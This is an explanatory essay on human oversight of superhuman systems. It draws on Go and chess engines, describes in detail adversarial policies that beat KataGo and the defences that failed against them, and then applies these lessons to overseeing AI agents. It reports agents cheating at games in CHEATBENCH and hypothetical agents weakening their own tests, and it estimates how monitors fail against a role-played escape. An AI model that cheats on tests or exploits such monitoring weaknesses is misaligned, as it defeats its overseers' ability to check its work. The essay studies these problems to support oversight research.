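An increase that began after 2008 can't be due to AlphaGo. Cerioli and colleagues note that it coincided with early Monte Carlo tree search programs, such as Crazy Stone. But those programs were much weaker than professionals, and Choi and colleagues found no improvement in move quality after the 2015 version of Crazy Stone. Online play or changes in fashion seem at least as likely to have started the trend. Superhuman engines may then have accelerated it.

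Among human players, tension is highest in beginners' games, which are full of unsettled local fights, and falls steadily as players get stronger. Higher tension therefore doesn't mean better play, and the increase among professionals is a change of style in which they leave more of the board unresolved for longer.

People find this style difficult. In positions where the game was still close, the human error rate rose steadily through the late middlegame as unresolved fights accumulated, while programs in computer tournaments seemed to keep their error rates low throughout. Tiredness or time pressure may explain some of the human increase, even though Cerioli and colleagues chose tournaments with long time limits. They conclude cautiously that people have learned to play more complex positions but still find them harder to handle than engines do. The lack of gains in the later moves of the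 Korean games fits this conclusion, since a player can learn from an engine that a complicated plan is good without learning how to carry it out.

### Chess masters and a slower change

Chess players have had strong engines for longer. Bilalić and colleagues used Stockfish 16 to score 11.6 million moves from games played each year from 1985 to 2021 by the top 20 players overall, the top 20 under 20 and the top 20 over 65. The top players' decisions improved fairly steadily, with no clear jump, while the juniors improved suddenly around 1999. The neural-network engines of the late 2010s brought no visible benefit, except possibly to the seniors, but their improvement began too early for those engines to explain it.

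The correlation between the strength of the best available engine and the accuracy of the top players was 0.75. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because any two things that rose over the same 36 years will be correlated. The juniors' jump is more informative, but powerful home computers, online opponents and large game databases all became common at about the same time, so we can't tell from the study which of them mattered.

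Gaessler and Piezunka's study of chess in the 1980s, described by Bilalić and colleagues, is a better comparison. It found that West German players with access to chess computers improved more than Soviet players without them, but only players weaker than the computers benefited. The lack of any gain from Crazy Stone in Go fits this result. Both findings suggest that a program must be stronger than a player to teach that player much.

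Chess engines passed the best humans in the mid-2000s and then improved gradually. The neural-network engines of the late 2010s added less than 30 rating points to engines that were already far stronger than any human. Go professionals went from facing programs they could easily beat to facing superhuman ones within about two years, so they had much more to learn at once. Bilalić and colleagues also left out the first ten moves of each chess game because they are well-known theory. This excludes part of the opening, where the Go players gained most, although top chess players often prepare well beyond move ten.

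Magnus Carlsen said in 2019 that AlphaZero had made him a very different player. His moves in 2018 and 2019 were among his most accurate, though not quite as accurate as at his peak around 2012 and 2013. Yet he went unbeaten in 125 games between July 2018 and October 2020. Perhaps he had learned to give his opponents harder problems, which would improve his results without bringing his own moves closer to Stockfish's. Or he may have changed his style and overestimated how much it helped. One player's record can't show which explanation is right, but it is a good reason not to measure what someone has learned by accuracy scores alone.

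### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

These players all chose their own lessons. Researchers at Google DeepMind instead tried teaching directly, in an experiment that Schut and colleagues published in the journal PNAS in 2025. They looked for patterns in AlphaZero's internal activity that distinguished its preferred lines of play from inferior ones, and called these patterns concepts. They kept the concepts that rarely showed up in human games and that a weaker network could learn from example positions.

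Four grandmasters first chose moves in positions that illustrated the concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's choices and continuations for those positions, and finally tried new positions that illustrated the same concepts. All four chose AlphaZero's moves more often in the final set than in the first.

The study had no control group, so the grandmasters may have improved because they learned the concepts, because they got used to the format, or because they noticed that the right answer was usually a move they would normally reject and began to look for surprising moves. A control group could have studied AlphaZero's answers to equally surprising positions that illustrated other concepts. If that group had improved just as much on the final set, the concepts would not have been responsible for the improvement.

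The experiment also included only four players. If the two sets were equally difficult and nobody had learned anything, each player would have at most an even chance of doing better on the second, and all four would improve by luck about one time in sixteen. The result is encouraging, but it doesn't establish that the grandmasters understood the concepts, or that they could use them in a game, where nobody tells a player which positions call for an unusual idea.

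Unlike ordinary engine training, the experiment tested players on positions they had not studied, so remembering the earlier answers would not have been enough. The large Go studies could not separate recall from transfer as directly.

### Explaining engine moves in words

AlphaZero's concepts came without names or descriptions. A human teacher would normally give a reason for a move, such as "this move traps the bishop", and language models can now write such explanations for any position. But a plausible explanation may have nothing to do with why the move is good.

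In *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, Press and Golubev (2026) devised a way to test explanations of why an engine's move is better than another. Their program takes the engine's best move and a weaker alternative, and uses Stockfish to generate positions that could follow each one. A language model has to find a property that is present after the good move and absent after the weaker one. It writes the property as a short piece of code, which the researchers check on 24 new positions. A third of these come from lines that start with the good move but lose the advantage later. The researchers can use them to detect properties that merely describe the board. For example, "Black has a pawn on d6" may be true after the good move without being the reason for Black's advantage.

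The score is the lowest of three accuracies, one for each kind of position. When Anthropic's model Fable 5 proposed explanations directly, it averaged 0.03. Press and Golubev's method first has the model build up a list of properties that are more common in winning positions than in losing ones, then picks from that list. This raised Fable 5's average to 0.30, the best of the eight models they tried. That is still below the average of about 0.35 that a rule answering yes or no at random would get with eight new positions of each kind. Real properties can score lower than random answers because they often stay the same from one position to the next, and a property present in all 24 positions scores zero.

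Fifteen titled chess players saw pairs of positions, each with two explanations of why one position was better, and chose the explanation they preferred. They chose the new method's explanation in 59.9% of 232 comparisons. The 95% confidence interval runs from 48.5% to 70.9%, so the players may have had no real preference. When two players judged the same question, they agreed only 63% of the time.

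Choosing the better of two explanations is different from learning from one. To test learning, the researchers could give one group of players the engine's moves with explanations and another group the moves alone, then have both groups find good moves in new positions. A third group should receive convincing but false explanations. If those players felt as well taught as the first group, a player's satisfaction with an explanation would be a poor guide to its value.

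Press and Golubev say they are not trying to reproduce the engine's internal reasoning. An overseer has more reason to care about this than a student, who can use a good idea wherever it came from. The overseer may want to know whether the engine chose a move for a reason that will still hold in the next position, and she can't learn that from an explanation that another program wrote afterwards.

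### What this means for training overseers

The Go professionals learned after their games, when they could check any move with the engine and immediately get an answer that was nearly always right. These conditions were very favourable for learning, and the method worked best on positions that came up repeatedly. An overseer whose work is repetitive could probably make similar gains by reviewing past cases, if she had an equally reliable source of answers.

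Even so, players who trained with the engines remained much weaker than them. Shin Jinseo has studied with superhuman engines since 2017, and he still received a two-stone handicap in the 2026 match against KataGo that Lantz describes.

The studies also measured whether players chose better moves, not whether they could recognise a stronger player's bad moves, which is the skill oversight requires. The two skills are probably related, but a player may learn to copy an engine's openings without getting better at finding its mistakes. In a direct test, players would review an engine's moves, some of them deliberately bad, before and after training. Training would have helped if they rejected more of the bad moves without rejecting more of the good ones. If they only became more willing to accept the engine's moves, they would reject fewer good moves but miss more bad ones.

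A player who learns from the engine she will later oversee will tend to pick up its mistakes along with its strengths, because she uses its evaluation to check whether she is right. She would do better to study with a different engine, or from finished games and exact endgame databases, where the answer doesn't depend on the first engine's evaluation.

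## Attacks that beat superhuman Go programs

One of the mistakes players might learn from KataGo can make it lose a completely won game. Wang, Gleave and colleagues found this mistake in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023) by training an adversarial policy, a program trained only to beat one particular opponent. Their program wins nearly every game against KataGo at superhuman settings, but it loses to beginners.

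### Training against a fixed opponent

KataGo learned from self-play, so both sides in its training games had the same habits. Wang and colleagues instead had a new network, the attacker, play against a frozen copy of KataGo. They trained the attacker only on its own moves so that it would learn to beat KataGo rather than imitate it. The attacker could only place stones or pass, like any other player. Its one advantage was being able to run KataGo's network on any position, which anyone who downloads KataGo can do.

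This access let the attacker use KataGo's own network to predict its opponent's replies when searching ahead. An ordinary Go program searches as if its opponent chose moves the way it does, so it would discard moves that work only because KataGo answers them badly. The attacker's search could find those moves.

An attacking network that starts from random settings loses almost every game against full-strength KataGo and has few wins to learn from. The researchers therefore trained the attacker first against an early, weaker version from KataGo's public training history, and moved to a stronger one whenever the attacker's win rate passed a threshold. After reaching the strongest version, they gradually raised the number of visits KataGo used, up to 131,072 per move.

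The first attacker trained against KataGo won by getting it to pass too early. The attacker secured one corner and left a few stones scattered across KataGo's much larger territory. KataGo then passed, and the attacker ended the game by passing too. Under the computer rules in use, hopelessly surrounded stones stay on the board at the end, so the scattered stones kept KataGo from scoring the territory around them, and the attacker won on points. Training the attacker took only 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search.

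People normally agree to remove such stones before counting, so the trick is little evidence of how well KataGo reads a position. It failed once KataGo used 32 visits, and a hand-written rule against early passing blocked it completely. Wang and colleagues added that rule to KataGo and used about 14% of KataGo's training compute to train a second attacker against the repaired program. This attacker found the cyclic attack.

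### The attack on the board

In one game that the researchers analyse in detail, the attacker's first moves are so poor that KataGo's estimate of its chances of winning passes 90% before move 10. Around move 20, the attacker starts a small group in one quarter of the board. The group looks dead, and KataGo surrounds it. From move 74, the attacker uses its other stones to surround KataGo's stones, which by now form a connected ring around the small group.

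A ring like this is in danger when it is running out of liberties, the empty intersections next to it. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved its ring with a straightforward move and won by a huge margin. It played elsewhere and lost the ring, which decided the game. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the researchers' website, notes that the program typically has many chances to save its ring. The Go expert on the team thought that someone who had played for only a few months might have found the saving move.

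### A high win rate from a weak player

The table gives the cyclic attacker's results against the strongest KataGo network of 2022, without the added rule about passing.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that this network is superhuman above about 128 visits. At ten million visits, a single move takes more than an hour on a powerful home computer. The 72% win rate comes from only 50 games, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 58% to 83%, but even 58% would be high against such a strong opponent.

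A score of 97.3% against KataGo at 4,096 visits would put the attacker about 620 Elo points above KataGo. Even at 512 visits, KataGo would be more than 600 Elo points above the best human. However, a Go novice on the team beat the attacker by 36.5 points in one game and 65.5 in another. Over more than 2,300 games on a public server, the attacker settled at about 17 kyu, a novice's rank. No single rating scale can describe these results, because the attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and novices beat the attacker.

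More search helps KataGo but doesn't remove the weakness. With 500,000 visits, KataGo found a winning move in eight of ten positions where it had missed its last chance to win at 1,600 visits. But with further training, the attacker began to set traps that require looking further ahead. When it beat KataGo at ten million visits, the ring was already lost an average of 8.4 moves before the capture, compared with 6.4 moves when an earlier attacker beat KataGo searching far less. Even with a billion visits, KataGo chose a losing move in all five positions tested from games it had lost at one million.

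### Ninety-nine per cent until the last moment

KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at more than 99% for most of a game that it went on to lose. The estimate then collapsed, often just one move before the capture, when it was usually too late to save the ring. This error lasted much longer than AlphaGo's in its fourth game against Lee Sedol, where the estimate stayed too high for eight moves. In some games, KataGo's estimate swung wildly before settling on a loss, which might have alerted an observer, but not reliably.

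The attacker's own value network gave less extreme estimates than KataGo's, and they changed more slowly. During these games, a program that plays like a novice was therefore a better guide to the result than a superhuman one. The attacker had trained on many such positions and their outcomes, while KataGo had trained on very few. The attacker's network had learned only to predict games against KataGo, so it couldn't replace KataGo as a general judge of positions. Still, the comparison suggests that experience with the relevant kind of position can matter more for a monitor than playing strength.

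How often a 99% estimate is right also depends on how many of the games are attacks. Suppose the estimate is right 99% of the time in ordinary games but only 3% of the time against the cyclic attacker. If one game in a hundred is an attack, the estimate is right about 98% of the time, and an overseer would hardly notice a problem. If half the games are attacks, it is right only 51% of the time. The overseer could not tell from years of good results in ordinary games which situation she was in.

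Wang and colleagues also isolated the ring as the source of the error. They took positions with a complete ring and changed one or two stones to break it. The change had almost no effect on the score, the best moves or the safety of any group, but many versions of KataGo evaluated the two boards very differently. An overseer can use this kind of test even if she can't judge either position herself. If the engine gives very different evaluations to two positions that should be about equally good, at least one of the evaluations is wrong. But she has to know which changes shouldn't matter, and before the attack hardly anyone had a reason to try breaking a ring.

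### What people could do with the discovery

Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied the attacker's game records and then used the method himself without computer help. He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest bot then available on the Go server KGS, a version of KataGo set up by somebody else. That small sample is consistent with a true win rate as low as 68%, but even that rate would be extraordinary for a human. He also won after giving the bot three, five and nine handicap stones. A professional given nine stones would be practically certain to beat any person or program.

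In his attack, Pelrine set up a small group for the program to surround, surrounded the resulting ring of stones, and made sure he could capture it before the program defended. Meanwhile, he had to hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to win the game. That takes skill, so a beginner who had read a description of the attack would probably still lose.

He also beat Leela Zero at 100,000 visits. The trained attacker, which had learned only from games against KataGo, won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, another superhuman program. Other people have since used the attack against ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai. They seem to have understood a general idea and adapted it to new opponents. The studies of professional openings could not establish that players had learned this much from engines, perhaps because the idea behind the attack is simple enough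 to put into words.

But people didn't discover the attack. Many enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo for practice and analysis since it became public in 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited this weakness. Public use had revealed other faults. Go programs have misread ladders, which are long chases across the board that beginners learn early. They have also sometimes missed that a very large group was about to be captured, and gone wrong in a few extremely complicated openings. KataGo's developers dealt with these faults by giving the network extra information or adding positions to its training.

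The cyclic weakness was harder to find because large rings are rare in normal games, and no sensible player would give away most of the board to create one. An attacker that didn't need to play well was more likely to find it.

People also contributed to the search. Michael Dennis, one of the researchers, inspired the project by constructing a board position that KataGo handled badly. The paper includes a hand-made position that Black can always win by following a simple rule. If White plays between two of Black's groups, Black connects them, and otherwise Black connects any two groups. When KataGo plays both sides, Black loses 40% of the time.

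### Three defences and their new attackers

Go should be a good setting for fixing such a fault, because the attacker can make only legal moves, the program is already far stronger than any human, and an expert can explain the danger to a novice. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences by training new attackers against each.

The first defence adds examples of the attack to the training. In December 2022 David Wu, KataGo's main developer, began starting about 0.08% of its self-play games from hand-picked cyclic positions. Within months the original attacker won almost no games against the new networks. But after the attacker was trained further against them, it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits, still by capturing a ring. Tseng and colleagues used a new cyclic attacker against a December 2023 network that had received more than twice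 as much of this defensive training, and the attacker won 65% of games.

*Beyond the Board* (2024) also describes a different fault in the same network, called the gift attack. KataGo lets the attacker capture two stones for no apparent reason and then tries to recapture. A rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture, so the attacker plays at the key point and revives a group that seemed dead. The network's input marks the moves that this rule forbids, so it included the information needed to avoid the mistake. Even without the rule, KataGo would have gained nothing by giving up the stones.

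Wu added positions from both attacks to KataGo's training in February 2024. Another cyclic attacker, which made a larger, oblong ring, beat a KataGo network from May 2024 in 56% of games.

For the second defence, the researchers trained a defender against the latest attacker, then trained a new attacker against that defender, and repeated this for nine rounds. The final defender won most of its games against every earlier attacker, but the last attacker still won 42% of games against it at 65,536 visits. A separate attacker that had never played the earlier defenders won 81% at 512 visits, after training with less than 5% of the defender's compute. This attacker won only 4% at 4,096 visits, so the defence gave some protection against attacks trained with little compute.

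The third defence changes the type of network. Most or all of the programs that people had beaten used convolutional networks, which build up a picture of the board from small neighbourhoods. Tseng and colleagues trained a program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, they estimate that at 32,768 visits it plays at about the level of the best humans, just short of superhuman. The original attacker, without retraining, won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits, and a retrained attacker won 78% at 65,536 visits.

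| Defence | New attacker | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclic positions in training, December 2023 | Gift attack | 512 | 91% |
| Same network | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| More such positions, May 2024 | Cyclic, larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Last of the nine attackers | 65,536 | 42% |
| Same defender | Cyclic, separately trained | 512 | 81% |
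| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

These rows can't be used to rank the defences, because they differ in both the attacker and the number of visits. For example, the high figure for the gift attack was measured at a much lower number of visits, and that attack works less well as KataGo searches more.

In each of these failures, the new cyclic attackers mainly changed the size and place of the ring or the shape of the group inside it. Tseng and colleagues report that these differences hardly affect the right way to play and that people can easily handle all the positions. The defended networks had learned to handle the rings in their training examples, but not a rule that covered new variations.

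### Possible causes, and KataGo today

Wu suggested that the network passes information along a group from stone to stone without detecting when it has returned to the start of a ring. The network would then count the same liberties several times and greatly overestimate the group's safety. This would explain why closing or breaking the ring changes the evaluation so much. Wu's idea was about convolutional networks, but the transformer's failure shows that the fault can occur in other networks too.

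Tseng and colleagues now consider self-play the most likely cause. If both sides wrongly treat rings as safe, neither will attack them, and the error loses no games in training. That explains how the mistake could survive in the original KataGo, but a lack of examples can't be the whole explanation, because the defended networks were trained on a great many attacks on rings and still failed against slightly different ones.

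According to its training site, KataGo began using transformer networks for its main run in August 2026, after those tests, and they are stronger than all of its earlier networks. Their published ratings come from games against other KataGo networks, so the ratings don't measure how well they play against an opponent that deliberately builds rings. There seems to be no published test of the new networks against freshly trained attackers.

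The 2024 results give reasons to expect either outcome. The vision transformer was vulnerable, and Tseng and colleagues mention a hybrid network that other researchers found more resistant, though not immune, on a set of cyclic positions. But their transformer had learned only from self-play, whereas KataGo's new networks may have benefited from years of training data with added cyclic positions. Training a new attacker against one of the 2026 networks would settle the question. Trying the old attackers would be less informative, because earlier versions of KataGo had already learned to beat them.

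### Probing other strong agents

In January 2017, four professional poker players looked for weaknesses in Libratus, a program for two-player no-limit poker, and lost to it over 120,000 hands. They compared notes in the evenings, but overnight the program calculated better responses to the bet sizes they had been using, so a weakness they found one day might be gone the next. KataGo, by contrast, stayed fixed while the attacker trained. Tseng and colleagues suggest updating a program during an attack as a possible defence.

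Libratus's designers also aimed for a strategy close to an equilibrium, which no opponent can beat on average in a two-player zero-sum game. Idealised versions of self-play reach such a strategy, but KataGo's losses show that this guarantee doesn't apply to the real program.

In April 2019, OpenAI let the public play against OpenAI Five, its team of programs for the video game Dota 2. The programs lost only 42 of more than 7,000 competitive games. The loss count doesn't show whether the winners had found a weakness or played unusually well. Repeated wins by the same team with the same plan would be better evidence of a weakness than the overall loss rate.

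*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) reports a more recent case. In Generals.io, two players build armies on a map they can only partly see, and each tries to capture the other's base. The agent played on the public ladder for two months without being changed. It came first in all ten weekly standings and won 82.5% of its 1,147 rated games. It beat the player the community considers the best ever by 189 games to 67, and another top player by 32 to 18.

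The best player won 26% of 256 games against an agent that never changed. If he had found a trick as reliable as the cyclic attack early on, he would have won most of them, but he could have found one near the end with little effect on the total. All the replays are public, so someone could check whether his results improved with experience. His wins don't necessarily reveal a fault in the agent, because even a perfect player sometimes guesses wrong in a game with hidden information.

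The Generals.io agent's 189–67 record corresponds to a lead of about 180 rating points, far smaller than KataGo's estimated lead over the best human. Yet of these two "superhuman" programs, only KataGo, the stronger one, has a known weakness that makes it easy to beat. People failed to find such a weakness in KataGo for about three years, so their failure to find one in the Generals.io agent isn't strong evidence that none exists. A program trained to beat the agent would be a much better test.

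### Superhuman play and perfect play

In games small enough for an exact solver, researchers can measure how far a strong program is from perfect play. In *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, Kong, Ram and Yu (2026) call play superhuman if it beats human-level play or strong practical opponents, and perfect if it chooses a best move in every legal position. They trained AlphaZero-style programs on Connect Four and Chomp. In Connect Four, players drop discs to make a line of four. In Chomp, players take turns removing blocks of squares from a rectangular board, and whoever takes the poisoned corner loses.

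In Connect Four, the ordinary program made at least one mistake in each of 60 games against itself, usually within the first two moves. It matched the solver on 78.5% of moves. Some of the mismatches may be harmless, because the solver prefers a quick win to a slow one, but the program also made moves that turned won positions into drawn or lost ones. In positions reached by random moves, it matched the solver only 59% of the time. On a 10-by-11 Chomp board, the program matched the solver on 47% of moves even in its own games.

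Kong and colleagues then added the solver's answers to the training. On the same Chomp board, the new program made all 793 of its moves correctly across 60 games. From randomly reached positions, it chose a best move in only 29 of 35. A program can therefore look perfect when it chooses the path of the game and still be wrong in about one in six of the positions an opponent might lead it to. Similarly, KataGo's long record of good self-play didn't show how well it handled rings.

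These programs were modest and had not played humans, so the study shows that strong and perfect play differ but doesn't measure how large the difference is in a superhuman program. Full-size Go has no exact solver, but Husna and Müller (2024) used special endgame puzzles with known best moves to compare KataGo with perfect play.

### What an overseer can take from the ring

Encouragingly, experts who know about the rings used in these attacks can catch errors that a much stronger agent misses. It is less clear whether an ordinary player would notice the danger unprompted. The expert who judged that a player of a few months might save the ring already knew how the game ended. Novices beat the attacker, but it plays so badly elsewhere that they could have won without noticing any trap.

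An experiment could show players positions from these games, mixed with ordinary ones, and ask whether White can capture the marked group. Only some of the players would see KataGo's estimate. After AlphaGo had won three games against Lee, commentators hesitated to call its bad moves bad, so players who see an estimate of 99% might well abandon a correct answer.

There is better evidence for the worrying interpretation, that a stronger program used as a monitor can be confidently wrong. Researchers could compare KataGo's estimate with the result in thousands of games. Adding a second program would not necessarily help, since Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and the vision transformer were all vulnerable to the same attack. Searching longer was not enough in the hardest positions.

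How much a human overseer adds depends on the program's opponent. Errors of this kind are too rare in ordinary games for frequent vetoes to help, but an attacker makes them common, and a veto can then do more good than harm if the overseer knows what to look for. A player who has learned to count the liberties of a ring-shaped group can reliably check for one specific fault, with little risk of vetoing the program's good moves.

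That rule would not have helped her against the gift attack. She might have noticed that KataGo was giving away two stones for nothing, but AlphaGo also gave away stones and points in games it went on to win. She would need to follow the line for a few moves, see that the rules forbid the recapture, and work out that the attacker's seemingly dead group will live, all of which a club player can do. In both attacks, she has an advantage over the program because she can finish a short, concrete check herself, but she would have no such advantage in a dispute about which side has better long-term prospects.

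## How far the findings apply to AI systems outside games

Simple rules let a club player catch KataGo's errors in the two known attacks. People now give much messier work to AI agents, language models that can run programs, edit files and use the web. Suppose an agent has rewritten a company's payroll software, and an engineer has to decide whether to put it into use. Her position differs from the Go player's in several ways, some of which make her task easier.

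### What changes away from the board

The program that attacked KataGo could only place stones or pass. The payroll agent is harder to oversee because the engineer can't list everything it could do. It might delete records, email a supplier or weaken the tests meant to check its work. But unlike a chess player, the engineer can set some of the rules. If she gives the agent only a copy of the database, it can't destroy the company's records, so she doesn't need to detect attempts to do so.

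Chess engines can make only legal moves, but AI agents told to win a game sometimes tamper with it or seek outside help. *CHEATBENCH* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured this by giving nine agents favourable positions in chess and Go and telling them that the games would test their playing ability. Two agents never cheated, and one cheated in every game. These rates don't show how often agents tampered with the game's files, because they also count asking an engine for moves, which the instructions did not explicitly ban.

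Both chess players can see the whole board, but the payroll agent may have read hundreds of files that the engineer has never opened, which makes its decisions harder to check. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a report from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), finds that many of the properties that allow people to monitor AI agents are weakening. However, the engineer can keep a set of old payslips out of the agent's reach and compare them with the new software's output.

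A chess game ends within hours, and nobody disputes the result. Payroll software might run correctly for eleven months and then fail at the end of the tax year, so an engineer who approved it finds out late whether she was right. She also can't settle an argument about the software by playing it out, as the debate proposal does in Go. She can tolerate more errors than a chess player, though, because a company can usually correct a wrong payslip the following month, while one blunder can decide a game.

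Go professionals improved most in positions they met hundreds of times. A company rarely replaces its payroll system, so the engineer gets little practice at judging this kind of work. Routine tasks give an overseer more practice. The engineer can also run the same AI agent on the same task ten times and compare the results, which she couldn't do with human staff. Differences between the runs would point her to parts of the software that may be wrong, but they wouldn't reveal an error the agent makes every time.

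A chess player also knows that her opponent is trying to win, so she can treat any free piece as a possible trap. The engineer doesn't know whether a strange piece of code is a clever improvement, an honest mistake or deliberate sabotage. But if the agent is trying to write good software, she is much better off than the chess player, because its errors won't be concentrated where she is least likely to look. Tests give only partial evidence of the agent's intent. Phan and colleagues point out that a low cheating rate shows only that an agent did not take the opportunities they had planted.

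The most serious difference is probably that overseers outside games have no independent program to judge the work. KataGo makes mistakes, but it can score nearly any ordinary Go position more accurately than a person can. No program can do the same for the design of a payroll system, although tests can catch wrong totals. AI agents also lack a rating that predicts their results across different kinds of work. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

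### Experts in place of an engine

When no objective result can show whether a judgement is correct, researchers who study judgement usually compare one expert's with another's. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) made this comparison for AI safety research proposals. Ten safety researchers scored 135 proposals written by the language model Claude Opus 4.6. Each proposal had four scorers, who then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

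The finished test has 92 pairs of proposals, and a model has to say which proposal in each pair a researcher preferred. For each pair, the researcher had reported strong confidence and scored the two proposals at least two points apart on a five-point scale. Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would agree with these preferences 77% of the time. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, with a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way, so it was only narrowly better than chance. Nearly all the other models did no better than chance.

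The 77% figure applies to comparisons that the team selected for being clear. Across all confidence levels, researchers agreed with each other in 53% of comparisons before the discussions and 49% afterwards, close to the 50% expected by chance. Only the preferences that researchers held with strong confidence after discussion reached 68%, and requiring a two-point difference raised agreement further. Strong confidence was therefore informative here, unlike among the chess players in Delft, though the 68% is based on only 65 comparisons.

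There is no engine to consult when judging a research proposal, so the only standard is another researcher's opinion. If the researchers share a mistaken idea about what makes a good proposal, a model with better judgement would score lower for disagreeing with them.

Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. If that figure and the overall 60% come from the same runs, it agreed on only about 23% of the other 18 pairs, whose proposals answered the same question. Judges had instructions not to focus on how well a proposal answered its question, but the models did. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, the models' agreement on these pairs rose by 17 percentage points on average. Models might therefore improve a good deal once developers correct this error.

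A commenter on the forum version of *TASTE* objected that neither the people nor the models had enough time to form a considered opinion. Researchers had 90 minutes to read 15 proposals and another hour to discuss them, a total of ten minutes per proposal. The five-second chess experiment had a similar problem. More time might raise agreement by exposing misreadings, but only carrying out the research could settle a disagreement about whether a technique will work.

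*Beyond Better Ideas* (2026) compares AI judges with a human panel that ranked scientific proposals on 20 research questions. It measures agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. A single human reviewer averaged 0.57 against the panel, and the best AI judge, GPT-4.1, averaged 0.42. Ignoring ties, this means the reviewer put about 79% of pairs of proposals in the same order as the panel, and GPT-4.1 about 71%. An AI judge could also give scores close to the panel's average and still rank the proposals differently, which someone who checked only whether the scores looked reasonable would miss.

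People in *TASTE* judged an AI system's work that was within their own ability. Their poor agreement suggests that some judgements are unreliable well before an AI system surpasses its overseer.

### Weaker models in place of people

Another approach is to use a weak AI model as the overseer and a stronger one as the system it oversees. Researchers can then use questions with known answers and vary the gap in ability between the two models.

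Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). A small language model labelled examples, with many mistakes, and the researchers trained a larger model on those labels. They wanted to know whether the larger model would copy the mistakes or do better than its supervisor. They measured the share of the performance gap that it recovered:

$$\frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}$$

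The ceiling is the score of the same large model when it learns from correct answers. If the supervisor scores 60%, the student scores 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the student has recovered half the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling.

One of the tasks was to find the best first move in chess puzzles. The student could recover more than 40% of the gap when the supervisor was only a little weaker, but almost none with the weakest supervisors. Training a series of increasingly large models, each on labels from the one before, gave better results than training the largest model directly on the smallest model's labels.

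Those models are now several generations old. Calculating the ceiling also required the correct answers, which nobody would have for a task beyond human ability. Other researchers extended the method to image models and studied in theory when it should work. Oversight researchers also turned to methods that don't train the stronger model, such as having it argue its case before a weaker judge.

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) puts several such methods on a common scale. Language models played four games against each other in which one side oversees and the other tries to defeat the oversight. From the win rates, the researchers fitted two Elo ratings for each model, one for each role, and compared them with the model's general rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers.

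"Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight" proposes that a model's rating in a role stays flat until the model is capable enough to play the role, then rises in a straight line, and levels off once extra ability no longer helps. The paper uses the fitted lines to estimate how often an overseer would succeed against a system 400 points above it in general ability.

| Overseer's task | Estimated success at 400 points | Role that gains more from general ability |
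|---|---|---|
| Find a hidden traitor in a group | 13.5% | Overseer |
| Judge a debate | 51.7% | Overseer |
| Find a deliberate flaw in code | 10.0% | Overseen system |
| Prevent a role-played escape | 9.4% | Overseer |

A judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time, so the figure for debate is less impressive than its large lead over the others suggests. At this gap, none of the four methods gives an overseer much protection.

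The estimates also assume that the overseer uses the best number of intermediate steps. A trusted model first oversees a slightly stronger one, which then counts as trusted and oversees the next. Let *g* be the total gap in general ability and *b* the overseer's rating advantage over an equally capable opponent. If an extra point of general ability adds one point in both roles, the chance that all *n* steps succeed is

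$$P(n) = \left(1 + 10^{(g/n - b)/400}\right)^{-n}$$

Adding steps makes the gap at each step smaller, but every step has to succeed. If the total gap is 800 points and the task favours the overseer by 400, oversight succeeds 9% of the time with one step, 25% with two, 33% with four and 23% with ten. If the task favours neither side, oversight succeeds about 1% of the time with one step and slightly less often with two. Intermediate steps therefore help only when overseeing is easier than evading oversight for two equally capable models.

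These numbers are rough. The 14 models that Engels and colleagues tested differed by only 274 points, so the results at 400 points are extrapolations. The overseen models misbehaved because the researchers told them to, and a model that had learned to deceive in training might do it differently. The researchers tested only single steps of oversight and calculated the results for chains by treating the steps as independent. But successive overseers may miss the same flaw, just as several Go programs shared the cyclic weakness.

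The calculation also lets a model that was foiled in one game serve as the next overseer in the chain, though being foiled doesn't make it trustworthy. Ratings can also be misleading when one side has found a specific weakness in the other, as the cyclic attacker did in KataGo. All the overseers were language models, so the results don't show how a person would do.

### What an overseer can do outside a game

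A chess player has to move before her clock runs out, even if she doesn't understand the position, whereas an engineer overseeing an AI agent can usually stop it and examine what it is doing. According to AISI's *Technical primer* (2026), monitoring prevents harm partly by triggering automatic safeguards or human review, so the monitor doesn't have to know the right action itself.

Pausing an agent can help even when vetoing its actions does more harm than good. In the earlier invented example, an overseer did net harm with 10 justified vetoes and 49 mistaken ones. Suppose she instead pauses the work to investigate, and each justified pause saves a day of repairs while each needless one wastes ten minutes. She then saves ten days of repairs and loses about eight hours. Pausing is less useful when delay is dangerous, for instance during a cyberattack, or when the agent has already done something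 she can't undo.

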